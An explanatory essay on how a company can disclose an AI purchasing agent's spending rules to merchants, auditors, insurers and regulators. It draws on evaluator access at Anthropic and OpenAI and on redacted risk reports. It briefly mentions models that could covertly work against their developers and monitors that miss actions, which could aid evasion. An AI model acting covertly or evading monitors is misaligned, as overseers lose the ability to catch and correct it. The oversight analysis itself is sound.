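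The AI company xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after someone changed the prompt without authorisation and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, outsiders checked the public files and found a recent instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then deleted the instruction. Publication helped outsiders find a likely cause quickly, though it didn't prevent the bad instruction. They still had to take xAI's word that the published prompt was the one Grok was using.

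The company can get some of the same help by publishing the kinds of rule in its file without the figures. A careful reader could then point out a missing rule, but a dishonest merchant could exploit the gap. The company should therefore have an auditor look for gaps in private, and fix them before publishing the list.

### What a trading partner can read

A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol that lets agents from different organisations work together. Google launched it in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. An agent that uses A2A normally publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives its name, skills, web address and how clients can log in. The agent can also offer logged-in clients an extended card, with details that vary by client. The operator can sign a card so that readers can detect changes.

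The purchasing agent's public card might list only that it buys office supplies and that sellers must log in. The extended card shown to merchant-a could add that merchant-a is an approved seller, that each invoice needs an order number, and that some orders wait about two hours for a person. Neither card has to include the $500 cap. A2A has no standard field for a cap, because its cards mainly describe what an agent can do and how to reach it. A developer could add the cap through an extension, but should put it only in a card for readers entitled to it.

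Logging in proves merchant-b's identity, but the company's server still has to work out what merchant-b may see, and a mistake could send it merchant-a's card. An honest merchant may also keep an old copy. If the company drops merchant-c in March, then in June merchant-c's saved card may still describe it as approved, so each extended card should contain an expiry date. Selective disclosure can limit what each merchant receives, but a merchant can still forward it.

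Merchants are also poor judges of the rules. A seller gains from a high cap and careless approvals, so it has no reason to complain about either. It can usefully report that the gateway rejected a valid invoice, but the insurer needs an opinion from someone who doesn't profit when the company overpays.

### What an auditor can read

AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators much more access, on terms that an ordinary company could adapt. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six evaluators have company hardware and office space, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

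Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. In return, the METR team works under binding agreements. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

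Few evaluators get such terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. An insurer should treat their reports with caution, because it can't tell how many less favourable ones Anthropic blocked.

OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

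Apollo has published its terms in some detail, which makes them easy to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can propose others |
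| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the same condition for redactions in Apollo's reports.

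Critics object mainly to the assessors' limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, who Von Arx says "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

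The purchasing agent's auditor also needs to talk to employees. A clerk may know that merchant-c has started selling software by subscription, which version 7 doesn't show. Another may admit that people approve orders without reading them. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. The company's auditor could work under the same condition, since it can check the clerk's remark against the log. If half of all approvals came within four seconds of the request, the auditor could cite that as evidence without quoting anyone.

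The company can reasonably ask the auditor to leave figures, supplier names and account numbers out of the public report. It should agree on these categories with the auditor before the audit starts, when neither side knows what the auditor will find. The auditor also has to avoid wording that reveals a withheld figure indirectly. If it described the cap as "about four times the average order", a merchant who knew the average order was $125 could work out that the cap was about $500.

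### What readers of a redacted report can miss

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developer intends. The public could read a redacted version, while Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

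Jurkovic and colleagues did this work before METR gained employee-like access, and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. They state all of this at the top of the review, so readers know how independent the review was.

Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and unable to discover the mistake. A redaction shows that text is missing, but not whether that text would reassure or worry the reader. It may also hide bad news for a legitimate reason, since an example of an action that a monitor missed is evidence of weakness but could also help someone evade the monitor.

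The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report put the effect at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate for that indicator, but a reader might easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.5.

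METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the hidden information. Anthropic redacted a lot from METR's work on the speed-up. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

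METR (2025) reviewed the full text of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company removes text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. It now routinely asks all internal and external reviewers of the full version whether the redactions are appropriate.

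These cases are weak evidence about agents' rules, because a risk report presents evidence selected to support a conclusion, while a rules file is a list that a gateway applies. The reviews don't show that hidden rules tend to be worse than published ones, or that publishing a spending cap would improve it. But they do give the insurer a good reason not to rely on the company's summary of its file. A summary could truthfully describe the cap as "below $1,000" and leave out the lack of a daily limit. An auditor who has read the file can at least warn that the summary is too favourable.

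### How an audit can go wrong

An auditor may go easy on a company whose goodwill it needs. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies influenced how it worked and which redactions it contested.

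Reuters reports that experts are also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. The purchasing company can avoid this problem by letting the insurer choose and pay the auditor, then recover the fee through the premium. But because the insurer pays for fraud and not for delays, it might favor a spending cap too low for routine purchases, such as a printer. The auditor should therefore send its draft to the company and the insurer at the same time and record any change that either requests.

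An auditor with many clients is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

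Evaluators can limit the damage from a leak by restricting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. If the file has only four rules, the company can have the auditor read it on a company computer and take no copy away. If the auditor needs a copy, the company should add an invented merchant that appears in no other copy, so that a leak can be traced to that copy.

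Even a careful review goes out of date when the document it covers changes. Anthropic changed four parts of its risk update three days after publishing it, and listed the changes at the front so that reviewers could find them. When Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR promised another update if anything in the final text materially affected its opinions.

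Suppose the purchasing company changes its rules every three months and the auditor visits once a year. The auditor's opinion then applies to the current rules for only three months out of twelve. To make this visible, the auditor can put the version number and its commitment in the report. The insurer compares them with the company's daily statement about which rules are in force, and a mismatch shows that the auditor hasn't reviewed the current version. (A company that publishes a freshly salted value every day can send the insurer a fixed one in private.)

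### What the law lets authorities demand

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation includes the model's acceptable-use policy, which is its closest equivalent to a constraint document. The European Commission can also demand more information and run its own evaluation of a model. The only document that Article 53 requires providers to publish is a summary of the training content.

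The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once those rules apply to a product, its provider must give an authority the documents and logs needed to show compliance if the authority makes a reasoned request. The documents could easily include an agent's limits, because they have to explain how people oversee the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordering printer cartridges.

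Article 78 requires authorities to respect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk. They must also secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. The article doesn't entitle a provider to refuse a valid request on grounds of confidentiality.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

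SB 53 lets a developer redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the redacted version.

Neither law requires a company to publish its agent's permitted-action rules. SB 53 doesn't apply to the purchasing company, which doesn't develop frontier models. The company could still follow SB 53's terms in its own public summary by giving a reason for each omission ("figure withheld because sellers could price up to it") and keeping the unredacted original for five years.

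The insurer shouldn't take silence from regulators as approval, because they read only what they ask for, and neither law gives them a reason to ask whether an office pays too much for cartridges. A court could still order the company to produce the file in a dispute over a purchase.

### A disclosure plan for the purchasing agent

Before the insurance contract starts, the auditor writes down the rules it would expect for an agent that buys office supplies, and only then reads version 7. It finds no rule that prevents subscriptions or split orders. The company issues version 8, which adds a ban on subscriptions and a daily limit for each merchant. It also decides that, from the following month, a person will check a random quarter of the orders below $300.

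In the plan below, the staff who maintain the gateway can read every rule.

| Rule | Who else reads it in full | Evidence for everyone else | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sharing credentials | Everyone | None needed for the text; the auditor reports that the agent holds no credentials | The agent gets a new tool or login |
| Ban on subscriptions | Everyone | None needed for the text; the auditor reports that the gateway blocked a test subscription | A merchant changes how it charges |
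| Approved merchants | Auditor and insurer; each merchant sees its own entry | The auditor's finding that the gateway checks verified accounts rather than names | A merchant joins, leaves, or changes its owner or bank account |
| $500 cap and daily limit | Auditor and insurer | The fact that both limits exist, a commitment to the file and the auditor's opinion of the limits | Either figure changes or leaks, or the average order grows by a quarter |
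| $300 approval threshold | Auditor, insurer and approvers at first; everyone once random checks begin | Until then, the fact that a person approves larger orders | Random checks start, stop or change in frequency |

The auditor's public statement can be short:

```
Reviewed:       purchasing-agent, version 8
Commitment:     (32 bytes)
Read in full:   rules, gateway settings, 3 months of logs
Not seen:       contracts with merchants
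Opinion:        the limits suit the company's usual orders
Open problem:   half of approvals take under 4 seconds
Left out:       figures and supplier names
Effect:         the omissions do not change the opinion
Expires:        when version 9 takes effect, or after 12 months
```

The insurer gets a longer report with the figures. If the insurer disagrees with the auditor, it can ask for a lower cap or charge more for cover. Merchants get only the public statement and their own extended cards. If a merchant needs evidence that a particular order is within the agent's authority, the company can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

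An auditor who visits only once a year would miss most of the events in the last column, so someone at the company has to watch for them. The gateway can detect some of them, for example by refusing to load a new version until the auditor has signed it. A change of ownership at merchant-b won't appear in any file, so the company should require its merchants to report ownership changes, and the auditor can check company registers at the next visit.

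The company can't always wait for the auditor to sign a rule change. If the cap leaks on a Friday evening, the company should lower it at once and have the auditor review the change within five working days. Raising the cap or adding a merchant can wait for the auditor's approval. Some changes that seem to tighten the rules are harder to classify. Removing merchant-b after a break-in reduces the risk of fraud, but it may leave merchant-a as the only seller of toner, with no competing quotes to hold its price down.
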